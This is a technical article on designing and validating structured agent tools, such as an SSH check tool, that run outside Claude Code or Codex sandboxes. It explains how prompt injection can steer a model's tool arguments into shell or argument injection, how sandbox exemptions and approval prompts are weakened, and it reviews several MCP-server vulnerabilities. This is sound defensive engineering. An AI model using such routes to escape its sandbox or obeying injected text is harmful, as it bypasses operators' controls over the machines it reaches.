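# Structured tools outside an agent's sandbox: validating remote hosts and arguments against command injection

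## What a sandbox blocks and how a program is started

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that carries out operations for it. The program sends the model a request, performs the operations the model specifies, and returns the results, repeating until the model specifies no more. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands this way on a developer's own machine. To limit what a wrong command can do, both can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files and network hosts a process can reach.

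Some jobs do not work inside the sandbox. A common example is logging in to another machine over SSH (Secure Shell, the standard protocol for running commands on a remote computer). A possible remedy is a structured tool, a small program outside the sandbox that takes a few named values from the model, checks them, and builds the command itself. Whether such a tool is safe depends on how those values are handled between the model and the remote machine.

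### Tool calls and the origin of their arguments

A model can only produce text, and some of that text is a tool call. In Anthropic's *define tools*, a developer describes each tool to the model with a name, a plain description and a schema that lists the expected parameters. To call the tool, the model replies with the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a text format for named values. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer's application then extracts the arguments, runs the operation and returns the output; the model never receives the code. Whoever writes the tool therefore also writes the code that acts on real machines.

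Suppose an operator wants an agent to keep an eye on three servers without giving it a free login on them. A tool called `remote_check` could run one of three fixed checks (disk space, memory, uptime) on one of the three hosts. The arguments of a call would look like this:

```json
{"host": "web1", "check": "disk"}
```

Here `web1` is a host alias, a short name that the operator has bound to one machine, user, port and key.

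The JSON format does not guarantee that the values will be this harmless. The model writes them after reading its whole input, which includes the user's request but also web pages, source files, log lines and the output of earlier commands. Strangers may have written parts of that material. Prompt injection is text in it that steers the model into acting for the text's author. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that prompt injection can cause Codex to "fetch and follow untrusted instructions", and advises users to distrust web results even when they come from OpenAI's own pre-indexed cache.

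A tool can receive unsafe arguments even when the user is honest. Someone who asks the agent why `web1` is slow sends it to the server's logs, which contain whatever addresses visitors, including attackers, chose to request. The model can also make mistakes without an attacker. Anthropic notes that its smaller Haiku models may infer missing parameters, so a call may contain a host name that nobody supplied. The tool's author usually cannot tell these cases apart from inside the tool, and so has to treat every argument as a string of unknown origin.

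### What the sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is a useful example because Anthropic documents its limits in detail. It covers the shell commands that the model runs and any processes those commands start. Apple's Seatbelt framework enforces it on macOS, and a program called bubblewrap enforces it on Linux and WSL2 (Linux under Windows). The sandbox is off by default, and commands on native Windows always run without it.

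By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. It can read almost the whole disk, including credential files, unless the operator denies specific paths. The list of allowed network domains starts empty, and a new domain normally needs approval. These limits apply to the running process, so they hold whatever the model chose to run, even if a command does more than its name suggests. Claude Code evaluates permission rules, by contrast, on the text of a command before it starts.

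Much of the agent runs outside the sandbox. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules, so a sandbox setting that denies a path does not stop the Read tool from opening it. Command hooks, which Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session, have the user's full access, as do local MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools over this protocol, and a local one runs on the user's own machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes local servers as running "unconstrained on the host" unless the operator isolates the entire Claude Code process.

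If the operator writes `remote_check` as a local MCP server, it can reach the network and the SSH keys without anyone loosening the sandbox around shell commands. But the sandbox will not protect against mistakes in the tool, so a value that turns into a command inside `remote_check` runs with all the user's permissions.

### Why ssh cannot connect from inside

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code gives commands the proxy's address through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` and `ALL_PROXY`. The proxy checks the hostname of each connection against the allowed and denied domains.

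This works only if the program inside the sandbox reads those variables. The download tool `curl` does, and so does `git` over HTTPS. Plain `ssh` ignores them and tries to connect directly, which the sandbox blocks, so it fails even when the user has allowed the host. Anthropic lists most database drivers as having the same problem.

When a program does not use the proxy, the error messages do little to explain the failure. On Linux the user sees "Network is unreachable" or a failed name lookup, as if the server were down. On macOS the user sees "Operation not permitted" or a failed lookup. If a program does use the proxy but its host is not on the allowlist, the user gets a prompt or the program gets a 403 refusal. Editing the allowlist will not fix the first kind of error.

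Zed, a code editor with its own agent, has the same limit as Claude Code. Its documentation, *Sandboxing*, warns that SSH, FTP and raw socket clients on macOS and Linux may not work even after the user approves the host. The limit comes from this style of proxy, not from SSH itself. Docker's *Policies* describes sandboxes that allow SSH through a rule for the destination's IP address and port. In Claude Code, `git` over SSH works on Linux once the user allows the host, but it can still fail on macOS. `ssh` can also go through an HTTP proxy if it is configured to do so. *ssh_config(5)*, the Linux manual page for that configuration, gives an example that passes the connection to the networking program `nc`.

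Even with a route through the proxy, a sandboxed `ssh` may not be able to use the user's keys. Claude Code's sandbox can block the socket of `ssh-agent`, the program that holds those keys in memory. Hiding the `~/.ssh` directory from sandboxed commands is sensible, but it also hides the key files from `ssh`. For plain `ssh`, Anthropic suggests exempting matching command patterns from the sandbox, which gives those commands the user's full access. A structured tool is meant to give narrower access.

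### From text to a running program

A Unix-like operating system starts a program from a file path and an argument vector (argv), which is a list of separate strings. By convention, the first string is the program's name. The operating system does not split these strings or interpret quotation marks in them, so a string containing a space reaches the program as one string.

People at a terminal usually type a command string, which is one line of text for a shell, rather than an argument vector. The shell splits the line into words and interprets characters that have a special meaning. Quotation marks hold words together, a semicolon ends one command and begins the next, and a dollar sign introduces something to substitute. The shell then calls the operating system to start a program, with the resulting words as its argument vector. Most programming languages can start a program either through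 a shell with a command string or directly with an argument vector, and the calls often look alike.

A harmless disk check shows the difference. The program `df` prints the free space on the disk that holds a given path, and the path in this case contains a space. As a command string, the tool would hand the local shell this line:

```
ssh web1 df '/srv/monthly reports'
```

The shell takes the quotation marks as an instruction to keep the path together, removes them, and starts `ssh` with four strings. With an argument vector, the tool supplies the same four strings itself and no local shell takes part:

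```
["ssh", "web1", "df", "/srv/monthly reports"]
```

`ssh` receives the same thing either way. It takes `web1` as the destination, joins the remaining strings with spaces, and sends the server the remote command as one line without the quotation marks, `df /srv/monthly reports`. A typical shell on the server splits that line into three words, so `df` looks for two paths, `/srv/monthly` and `reports`, instead of one.

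The only harm here was a failed disk check, but the tool sent one path and two arrived, even though the argument vector was correct.

### Four places where a value can change its meaning

The first place is the local shell, which is involved only when the tool builds a command string. If the tool pastes a value into that string, the shell parses the value as part of the command. A semicolon inside a path would end the `ssh` command, and the shell would treat what follows as a new command on the operator's machine. This is shell injection, in which a shell interprets a value as commands instead of data. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists it as CWE-78. If the tool passes an argument vector instead, no local shell is involved.

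Even when `ssh` receives its arguments as separate strings, its option parser uses a leading hyphen to identify options. OpenBSD's manual for OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, puts options before the destination. If the model supplied `-V` as the host and the tool put it where the destination belongs, `ssh` would print its version number and exit without connecting to anything. That value is harmless, so it makes a good test, but the manual lists more than forty options, including one that accepts settings in the format of the configuration file. Supplying a value that the called program interprets as an option is argument injection (CWE-88). Splitting the strings correctly doesn't prevent it, because the program can still interpret a correctly separated string as an option.

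The third place is the program's configuration, which is the easiest to overlook because it does not appear in the tool's code. `ssh` reads settings from its command line, then the user's configuration file, then the system-wide one, and for most settings it uses the first value it finds. Some of these settings start other programs on the local machine. `ProxyCommand` names a command that makes the connection, and `Match exec` runs a command to decide whether a block of settings applies. Both commands run in the user's shell, according to *ssh_config(5)*.

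Values from the tool can enter those commands through token expansion, in which `ssh` replaces tokens such as `%h` and `%r` with the host and the remote user. A host name that the tool passed as a separate string can therefore still become part of a shell command. OpenBSD warns in its manual that `ssh` does not filter or escape characters with a special meaning to the shell, and that the user is responsible for keeping them out. The risk on a given machine depends on its configuration files, which the tool's author may never have seen.

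The last place is the remote shell, which broke the disk check. *SSH Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) gives the request that starts a remote command one string field for the command and no field for a list of arguments, so `ssh` has to join its arguments into one line. According to OpenBSD's *sshd* manual, the server passes that line to the user's login shell with the option `-c`, which tells a shell to run the text it receives. The remote shell can therefore treat a semicolon as a command separator even though it had no effect locally, where no shell parsed it.

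This surprises experienced people too. Watson (2020), in *Why are the arguments supplied for the command run through ssh interpreted*, worked through the same loss with `cat` and a quoted path, and complained on the OpenSSH developers' list that the `ssh` manual did not mention that arguments are joined. The current manual does. Watson's fix was to add a second layer of quotation marks inside the first, for the remote shell to remove. This works for a command typed once by hand, but a tool would have to quote every value by the rules of the remote account's shell, and the tool's author may not know which shell that is.

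## Deciding whether to make an exception and what the tool may accept

When a command fails in the sandbox, the operator can widen the sandbox by one path or host, exempt commands that match a pattern, let the agent retry the command outside the sandbox after approval, or build a structured tool. Each option gives the agent new access, and some give far more than the job needs. A structured tool takes the most work, so the other options are worth considering first.

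### Widening the sandbox by one path or host

Many failures need only a small change to the settings. If `kubectl`, the command-line client for Kubernetes clusters, cannot update its configuration file because the file is outside the project, the operator can add that path to `allowWrite` in Claude Code's settings. If the sandbox blocks a network host that the program needs, the operator can add the host to `allowedDomains`. Anthropic recommends opening the path rather than taking the whole program out of the sandbox, because this keeps every other limit in force.

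Codex has a similar setting for directories, called writable roots, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends for work that spans several directories. In its internal deployment of Codex, OpenAI adds a development directory as a writable root and pre-approves a short list of domains (OpenAI, 2026).

The new entry applies to every sandboxed command, not just the one that failed. In Claude Code, allowing a domain without a port number opens every port on that host. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let stolen data leave the sandbox. It also warns against making a directory on the shell's search path writable, because a sandboxed command could then plant a program there that something outside the sandbox later runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring.

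For plain `ssh` in Claude Code, allowing the host is not enough, because `ssh` ignores the proxy variables.

### Exempting a command pattern

Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting lists commands that run outside the sandbox, with no file restrictions and no network proxy. An entry without a wildcard matches one exact command, so `docker` covers only `docker` with no arguments, while `docker *` covers it with any arguments. Claude Code compares the entries with the text of the whole call, which may chain several commands. Anthropic's *settings reference* also lists forms of call that stay in the sandbox whatever the entries are. With `docker *` as the only entry, the results look like this:

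| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `docker build .` | leaves the sandbox |
| `npm ci && docker build .` | stays, because no entry covers `npm ci` |
| `cd build && docker compose up` | stays, because a `cd` anywhere keeps the call inside |
| `docker build . > build.log` | stays, because it redirects output to a file |
| `/usr/local/bin/docker build .` | stays, because the text begins differently |
| `make image`, which calls `docker` | stays, because the text does not mention `docker` |

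Several of these rules stop a second command from leaving the sandbox along with the exempted one, but they do not restrict the exempted command itself, which runs with the user's full access. Anthropic calls exclusion "a convenience, not a security boundary". An `ssh *` entry would let the model choose the options, the remote command and the host, which could be any machine that accepts the user's keys.

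Matching on text also ignores the files that a command reads. If a pattern covers an interpreter, or a script in the working directory, Claude can edit the file from inside the sandbox and then run it outside. `docker compose *` has this weakness because `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file that is usually in the project. A repository's own settings file can also add entries to the list, unless an administrator or the user has locked the sandbox settings.

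An exact entry gives the agent much less access. `ssh web1 uptime` fixes both the host and the remote command, and it takes one line in a settings file. For two or three commands that never change, this is probably better than a structured tool. It becomes impractical once the commands take values, because every combination needs its own entry.

### How Codex matches a prefix

Codex handles such exceptions with rules, a feature that OpenAI's *Rules* marks as experimental. A `prefix_rule` compares the beginning of a command's argument list with a pattern, then allows the command outside the sandbox, asks the user, or forbids it. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. A rule for checking the uptime of `web1` could look like this:

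```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["ssh", "web1", "uptime"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = [
        "ssh web1 uptime",
        "ssh web1 uptime --pretty",
    ],
    not_match = [
        "ssh web2 uptime",
        "ssh -v web1 uptime",
    ],
)
```

The `match` and `not_match` lines are examples that Codex tests when it loads the file. They catch a pattern that is wider or narrower than its author meant, provided the author thought of the right examples. The last line does not match because it has `-v` where the pattern requires `web1`.

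The second `match` example shows the weakness of a prefix rule, which fixes the first three strings but allows anything after them. `--pretty` is a harmless `uptime` option, but a fourth string containing a semicolon would also match and could pass a second command to the remote shell.

One of the rules that OpenAI published from its own configuration also leaves later arguments unrestricted. It allows `kubectl` followed by `get`, `describe` or `logs` to run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so that engineers can inspect resources while debugging. Because the prefix restricts the verb but not the resources, `kubectl get` can return stored secrets as well as a list of running containers if the user's account has that permission. The rule also allows `--kubeconfig`, an option that selects a different configuration file. OpenAI may consider this acceptable for its own clusters, but someone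 who copies the rule should know that it allows both.

Codex is more careful with shell scripts. If a call wraps a simple chain of commands in `bash -c`, Codex splits the chain and applies the rules to each command. If the script contains redirections, substitutions or wildcards, Codex treats the whole call as one `bash` command, so a rule for `ssh` will not match it. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, also exempts commands by pattern, with separate lists for commands that leave the sandbox automatically, those that need approval and those that never leave.

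### Retrying outside the sandbox with approval

An operator can also leave the decision until a command has failed. By default, Claude Code lets the model retry a blocked command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, which takes only that run out of the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the permission mode determines who approves the retry. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt with "unsandboxed" in its title. In auto mode, a separate classifier model judges the command. The `dontAsk` mode refuses the retry, and `bypassPermissions` runs it without asking.

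This suits a job that comes up once. The operator configures nothing in advance, and the reviewer sees the actual command instead of a pattern that might match it.

However, a user can easily remove the approval step by accident. An allow rule such as `Bash(curl *)`, which the user may have written only to avoid prompts, also approves retrying that command outside the sandbox. An ask rule for the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter restores the prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries, but commands that match `excludedCommands` still run outside the sandbox.

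Even when the prompt appears, people often approve it without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. In an Anthropic experiment, however, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

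The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so people may take more care with their own servers. Anthropic published the result to support its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In its engineering account, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. It advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A login on a production server seems to count as high-stakes.

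### What a structured tool gains and costs

With a structured tool, the operator decides in advance which commands can run. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a general shell tool gives the surrounding program only a command string, which has the same form for every action, while a dedicated tool gives it typed arguments that it can check, show to the user or record in a log. Someone reviewing a `remote_check` call sees a host and the name of a check, and does not have to work out what a shell command would do.

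The main drawbacks are the extra code and the lost flexibility. Someone has to write, review and maintain the tool, and the sandbox does not contain the damage if the tool has a bug. If `web1` is slow for a reason that none of the checks covers, the agent cannot diagnose the problem until someone adds another check.

In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid describes rebuilding an agent with only a shell and a media viewer, and finding that it completed about as many tasks as before. This informal report suggests that a structured tool will not make a strong model more capable. The reason to build one is to control what the model can do. Anthropic advises developers to keep reconsidering their dedicated tools as models improve, but expects some to remain worthwhile for high-stakes actions.

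The agent regains some of the lost flexibility if only the work that needs the SSH key runs outside the sandbox. `remote_check` can fetch log lines from the server, and the agent can then search, count and sort them with ordinary shell commands inside the sandbox.

In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (October 2025), the security firm Trail of Bits ranks the main designs for preventing remote code execution (RCE). It puts sandboxing first, the structured tool (which it calls a facade) second, and a list of safe commands without a sandbox last. The list comes last because everyday programs have too many options that can run code or write files for a filter to catch reliably. In its audits of three popular agents, the firm found that unchecked arguments could defeat the human approval step.

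An SSH tool is consistent with this ranking if it supplements the sandbox rather than replacing it. General shell commands should stay sandboxed while a few fixed checks run outside. An `excludedCommands` entry with a wildcard, or a `prefix_rule` that allows a command without a prompt, is close to the lowest-ranked design for whatever it matches.

One of the vulnerable agents used structured tools, so the design alone is not enough. The tool also has to check what it receives.

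### Type checks and content checks

A type check identifies the kind of value, such as a string or an integer, while a content check determines whether the tool should act on it. For example, `"web1"` and `"-V"` are both strings, but only `"web1"` is a host that `remote_check` should contact.

CVE-2026-7593 shows how little a type check achieves by itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-7593 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a command injection flaw in Command Executor MCP Server up to version 0.1.0. The developer, Sunwood-ai-labs, had written the server to run commands from an approved list. Glama's *Command Executor MCP Server*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, includes the source code. The tool had a single parameter, `command`, and its schema required only a string:

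```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "command": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["command"]
}
```

The server did try to check the content. It compared everything before the first space with the list, which by default contained `git`, `ls`, `mkdir`, `cd`, `npm`, `npx` and `python`. If that word was on the list, the server passed the entire string to a shell. A string that began with `ls` and continued, after a semicolon, with a different command therefore passed the check, and the shell ran both commands.

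According to the project's README, also on Glama, prefix validation prevented injection and the server did not use a shell. The code contradicts both statements. VulDB's April 2026 vulnerability report, *Sunwood-ai-labs command-executor-mcp-server 0.1.0 Command Injection*, lists no fixed version, and the maintainers had not responded when NVD published its entry in May.

Better parsing alone would not have fixed this server. `python` and `npx` exist to run code, so a list that allows them with any arguments excludes very little. The handler also did not enforce the schema that described the expected input to the model. The server's code declares the argument to be a string with a TypeScript cast, which has no effect at runtime, and the handler never checks the value's type.

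NVD's *CVE-2026-55581 Detail* describes a related mistake in mcp-shell, another MCP server for running commands. Before version 0.6.0, the program also validated only the first word, and its default Docker configuration allowed `/bin/bash`. A caller could therefore run `/bin/bash` and pass it any command as an argument.

Model providers can enforce part of a schema before the call reaches the tool. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting, `strict: true`, that restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema. This guarantees correct types and can limit values to a fixed list. However, the setting supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's software helpers move numeric limits such as `minimum` and `maximum` into the parameter's description, which the model can read but is not forced to follow. Some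 helpers check the response against the original schema afterwards.

A tool cannot assume that its caller used any of these safeguards. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. If a value is outside the permitted range, the server reports a tool execution error in the result with `isError: true` so that the model can correct the call and try again.

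### Choosing parameters that the tool can check

Content checks are easiest when few values are acceptable. For the name of a check or a service, the author can list every allowed value and compare the input with that list. The author does not have to consider semicolons, hyphens, spaces or unusual Unicode characters, because a string that contains an unexpected one will not match. With a denylist, the author has to think of every dangerous character in advance.

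Quantities such as a number of log lines must be bounded integers. Without an upper limit, a request for ten million lines could fill the model's context or tie up the server. In Python, the type check `isinstance(value, int)` also accepts `True`, which counts as an integer equal to 1, and the command then receives the word `True` instead of a number.

The best parameter for specifying a machine is a host alias. The model sends `web1`, and the tool looks up the connection details in a table that the operator wrote. The model cannot direct the tool to a new machine, and the tool's author doesn't have to decide which strings are valid host names. However, the operator has to edit the table whenever a server is added or replaced.

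A model can still pick the wrong value from a closed set. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Similarly, a model could check `web2` when the user meant `web1`. That mistake is a nuisance in a read-only check but could cause an outage if the tool restarts services, so a restart tool may need a confirmation step even if it accepts only valid values.

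The tool should fix everything else that determines what runs. In particular, the model never supplies:

- The program path. The tool names the full path of `ssh`, because a bare name leaves the choice of program to the search path.
- Options. The tool's author chooses them, since a single option can change where `ssh` connects or what it starts locally.
- The key. The host alias determines it, so the model cannot try a more powerful key on the same machine.
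- The configuration file. Settings in an SSH configuration can start other programs on the operator's machine.
- The environment. Anthropic points out that a variable set in front of a command can change which program runs, and Claude Code ignores attempts by a repository's settings to set variables such as `HOME`.

A catch-all optional parameter such as `extra_options` undoes the other checks, because it lets the model change the command in ways the tool's author has not listed. Authors are often tempted to add one to save themselves work later.

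### The schema for `remote_check`

The first sketch of `remote_check` took only a host and a check. A more useful version has three hosts, four services and three checks. `disk_usage` needs only a host. `service_status` also needs a service, and `tail_log` needs a service and a number of lines from 1 to 500. As an MCP tool, it could have this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "remote_check",
  "description": "Run one read-only check on a named server. disk_usage takes no other values. service_status needs service. tail_log needs service and lines.",
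  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "host": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["web1", "web2", "web3"]
      },
      "check": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["disk_usage", "service_status", "tail_log"]
      },
      "service": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["nginx", "app", "worker", "cron"]
      },
      "lines": {
        "type": "integer",
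        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 500
      }
    },
    "required": ["host", "check"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

`enum` lists the only values a parameter may have, and `additionalProperties: false` rules out parameters that the schema does not name.

The schema still permits calls that make no sense, such as `disk_usage` with a number of lines, or `tail_log` without a service. It accepts 3 hosts × 3 checks × 5 choices of service (four names or none) × 501 choices of lines (500 numbers or none), which makes 22,545 combinations. The tool's code has to reject the meaningless ones:

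```python
HOSTS = ("web1", "web2", "web3")
SERVICES = ("nginx", "app", "worker", "cron")
FIELDS = {
    "disk_usage": {"host", "check"},
    "service_status": {"host", "check", "service"},
    "tail_log": {"host", "check", "service", "lines"},
}

def validate(args):
    if type(args) is not dict:
        raise ValueError("arguments must be an object")
    check = args.get("check")
    if type(check) is not str or check not in FIELDS:
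        raise ValueError("unknown check")
    if set(args) != FIELDS[check]:
        raise ValueError("wrong parameters for this check")
    if args["host"] not in HOSTS:
        raise ValueError("unknown host")
    if "service" in args and args["service"] not in SERVICES:
        raise ValueError("unknown service")
    if "lines" in args:
        n = args["lines"]
        if type(n) is not int or not 1 <= n <= 500:
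            raise ValueError("lines must be an integer from 1 to 500")
```

The function rejects bad values instead of repairing them. If it reduced a request for 5,000 lines to 500, the model might treat the result as the whole log. Removing suspicious characters from a host name is worse, because what remains could be a valid name different from the one requested.

After these checks, each host has one `disk_usage` call, four `service_status` calls and 4 × 500 `tail_log` calls. The total is

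3 × (1 + 4 + 4 × 500) = 6,015.

All but 15 of them are `tail_log` calls, many of which differ only in the number of lines. If the operator offered just 20, 100 or 500 lines, the total would fall to 51, and `enum` could replace `minimum` and `maximum`. Either total is small enough for a program to list every permitted call with the command the tool builds for it. A reviewer can then check the whole list instead of guessing which inputs might cause trouble.

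A free `command` field has no such list. It has about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible values even if we count only 20-character strings of the 95 printable ASCII characters, and a reviewer would have to predict how a shell interprets each one.

The operator can also use the list to decide whether calls need approval. If the operator would be content for any of the 6,015 calls to run at any time, the agent can use the tool without asking for approval. If a service writes passwords to its log, the operator should take that service off the list.

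The first feature request will probably be for a search term in `tail_log`. Accepting any string would make the list of permitted calls too long to review and raise again the question of which characters are safe. The agent can instead search the returned lines inside its sandbox, although it will miss entries beyond the 500-line limit. If users often need older entries, the operator could add a few fixed searches, such as errors from the last hour, each with its own name in the `check` list.

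## Starting the program without a shell

None of the values that `remote_check` accepts contains a character with a special meaning to a shell, so even a carelessly built command string would currently run as intended. That could change when someone adds a parameter whose values can't be limited to a short list, such as a file path. Starting `ssh` directly with an argument vector is no harder than using a shell, and it protects later parameters as well as current ones.

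### What a shell does with special characters

A tool that reports free disk space might build its command string by writing a path after `df`. The table shows how a Unix shell treats each class of special character in that path, with a harmless test value for each.

| Characters | What the shell does | Test value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separators (`;` and `&`) | ends one command and starts another | `a;b` | the shell looks for a program named `b` |
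| Pipes and redirects (the vertical bar, `<` and `>`) | connects the command to another program or a file | `a<b` | the shell tries to open a file named `b` |
| Substitution (`$` and the backtick) | inserts a variable's value or another command's output | `$HOME` | `df` reports on the home directory |
| Quotes and backslashes | changes where a word ends or which characters are special | `a'b` | the shell complains of a missing quotation mark |
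| Globs (`*`, `?` and `[`) | replaces a pattern with the names of matching files | `*` | `df` receives the names of the files in the current directory |
| Line breaks | ends the command, as a semicolon does | `a` and `b` on separate lines | the shell looks for a program named `b` |

Without a shell, `df` looks for one file with exactly the name given, for each of the six values, and reports that it doesn't exist. Any other result means that a shell has interpreted the value.

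Separators, pipes, substitution and line breaks are the most serious, because they can start another program. A redirect can overwrite a file. Globs can also do harm, because they make the program's arguments depend on which files are in a directory. Line breaks are easy to forget when writing a denylist, since they don't look like punctuation and many log viewers hide them.

### The same call with and without a shell

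In Node.js, `exec` starts a shell and gives it a command string. `execFile` and `spawn` start the program directly and take its arguments as a list.

```js
// A shell reads the path
exec(`df ${path}`, callback);

// df receives the path as one string
execFile("/bin/df", [path], callback);
```

Python uses one function for both, and the `shell` argument makes the difference:

```python
# A shell reads the path
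subprocess.run(f"df {path}", shell=True)

# df receives the path as one string
subprocess.run(["/bin/df", path])
```

The Node.js *Child process* documentation tells developers never to pass unsanitized user input to `exec`. Python's *subprocess* documentation recommends passing arguments as a list, and the module doesn't use a shell by default.

Passing a list does not help if the developer turns the shell back on. With `shell: true`, Node joins the items with spaces, without escaping them, and passes the result to a shell. On Unix-like systems, Python instead treats the first item as the whole command and passes the rest as arguments to the shell, so `["df", path]` with `shell=True` runs `df` without a path and reports on every disk. Reviewers should therefore search for the `shell` option as well as for `exec`.

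The repair can be small, as it was for a high-severity flaw (CVE-2026-25546) in godot-mcp, an MCP server for the Godot game engine. According to GCVE's *GHSA-8JX2-RHFH-Q928* (2026), the server passed a parameter called `projectPath` to `exec`, so an attacker who influenced the path could run any command with the server's permissions. Several tools accepted the parameter, including the ones for creating a scene and loading an image. The developer fixed the flaw in version 0.1.1 by replacing `exec` with `execFile`.

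A parameter can allow command injection even if it only describes the command. In ssh-mcp, a server that gives agents SSH access, the model could attach a description of what a command was for. According to an older README in Glama's *SSH MCP Server*, the server appended this description to the command as a comment. A shell ignores a comment only until the end of the line. BlackBird_BB (2026), in *tufantunc ssh-mcp 1.5 Command Injection*, reported that the server escaped the `#` character in the description but not line breaks. In a mode that used `su` to become the administrator, the server wrote the text into an open root shell, which ran anything after a line break as a new command.

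The server kept a shell open on the remote machine and sent input to it, so switching to `execFile`, which only changes how a local program starts, would not have fixed this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-7039* (2026) lists versions up to 1.5.0 as affected and states that the project had not responded. The project has since released version 2. Its README, in Glama's *SSH MCP Server v2*, calls the description parameter "an injection vector" and reports that the developer removed it. Version 2 also avoids persistent `su` shells and strips line breaks from other metadata.

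Removing the parameter was better than escaping it more carefully, because the remote machine never needed the note. If an operator wants the model to explain its calls, the tool can write the explanation to a local log rather than the command.

### What a direct launch leaves open

If the tool starts the program directly, none of the characters in the table has a special meaning on the local machine. The tool also loses the shell's features, so a path such as `/var/log/*.log` no longer expands and `>` no longer sends output to a file. If the job needs either feature, the tool's author has to implement it in the tool's code, where the model cannot change it.

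Argument injection is still possible, and `ssh` still sends its remote command to a shell on the server.

A direct launch also does not help if the program is a shell or a language interpreter, like the `/bin/bash` on mcp-shell's allowlist. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55580* advises operators never to allow either. Version 0.6.0 of mcp-shell narrows its default allowlist to `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `head` and `tail`, but `find` has options that start other programs, so the arguments still need checking.

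### Why quoting is a weaker repair

Some developers keep the command string and quote each value. The quoting must follow the rules of the shell that reads the string. In a Unix shell, double quotes make the shell treat semicolons and globs as plain text, but it still performs substitution. Inside single quotes, the shell treats everything as plain text except another single quote, which ends the quotation. Python's `shlex.quote` handles embedded single quotes correctly, so a careful developer can make quoting work on Linux.

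The same single quotes do not work on Windows, where the usual shell, `cmd.exe`, does not treat them as quotation marks. An ampersand between them still separates two commands. In *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS*, Farris asked Python's maintainers to add a warning, because the documentation recommended `shlex.quote` without mentioning that it was only for Unix shells.

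CVE-2026-5603 appears to be an example of this mistake in an agent tool. It affects magento2-dev-mcp, a server that lets coding assistants manage an online shop built with Magento 2. The original report, *elgentos magento2-dev-mcp <=1.0.2 Command Injection* (Chen, 2026), lists eleven tools that put parameters into a command string and ran it through a shell. The parameters included a database query, a cache key and a module author's email address. The report does not mention quoting or Windows.

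Armor1, a security vendor, reports in *How to Check Your MCP Server for CVE-2026-5603's Vulnerability Pattern* that the server quoted its parameters in sixteen tools, but with single quotes that failed on Windows. Armor1 sells a scanner that looks for such flaws and calls this one critical. The public record in GCVE (2026) rates it medium, at 5.3 out of 10. The two accounts of the code differ, but passing the parameters as a list to an ordinary program fixes the flaw in either case, because nobody has to decide which quotes to use.

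Quoting also fails when a developer forgets it. Every place in a tool that builds a command string must call the quoting function correctly, including any added later. A single function that launches every program with an argument vector is easier to review.

### Batch files on Windows

Armor1 recommends `execFile` and describes it as safe on both Linux and Windows. That is right for ordinary programs, but the description doesn't cover batch files (`.bat` or `.cmd` scripts). Many command-line tools on Windows are batch files, including `npm` and `npx`.

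Unix passes arguments to a new program as a list of strings. On Windows, `CreateProcess` takes one line of text, and the new program splits that line itself. When a developer supplies a list, Python or Node joins it into one line, adding quotes and backslashes the way most programs expect, so that the program can recover the original list.

A Windows batch file cannot be started without a shell, because `cmd.exe` has to run it. Sun explains in *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True* that `CreateProcess` puts the path of `cmd.exe` and the option `/c` in front of the command line, which `cmd.exe` then parses as a command. `cmd.exe` follows different rules from those Python or Node used to build the line, so an argument can become a second command even though the developer supplied a list and did not request a shell.

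In April 2024, the Rust project disclosed this problem in its own standard library as CVE-2024-24576. Rust did try to escape arguments for batch files, but an attacker could get around the escaping. Albini (2024), in *CVE-2024-24576*, rated the flaw critical for programs that pass untrusted arguments to batch files on Windows, and stated that it affected no other use. The three languages now handle batch files differently:

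- Rust improved its escaping, but its developers found no method that was correct in every case. According to the public record, *CVE-2024-24576*, Rust 1.77.2 and later return an `InvalidInput` error when they cannot escape an argument safely.
- Node refuses to start a `.bat` or `.cmd` file with `spawn` unless the developer turns on the `shell` option. A comment in Node's own test, on GitHub, gives the reason: "it's sometimes impossible to escape arguments unambiguously."
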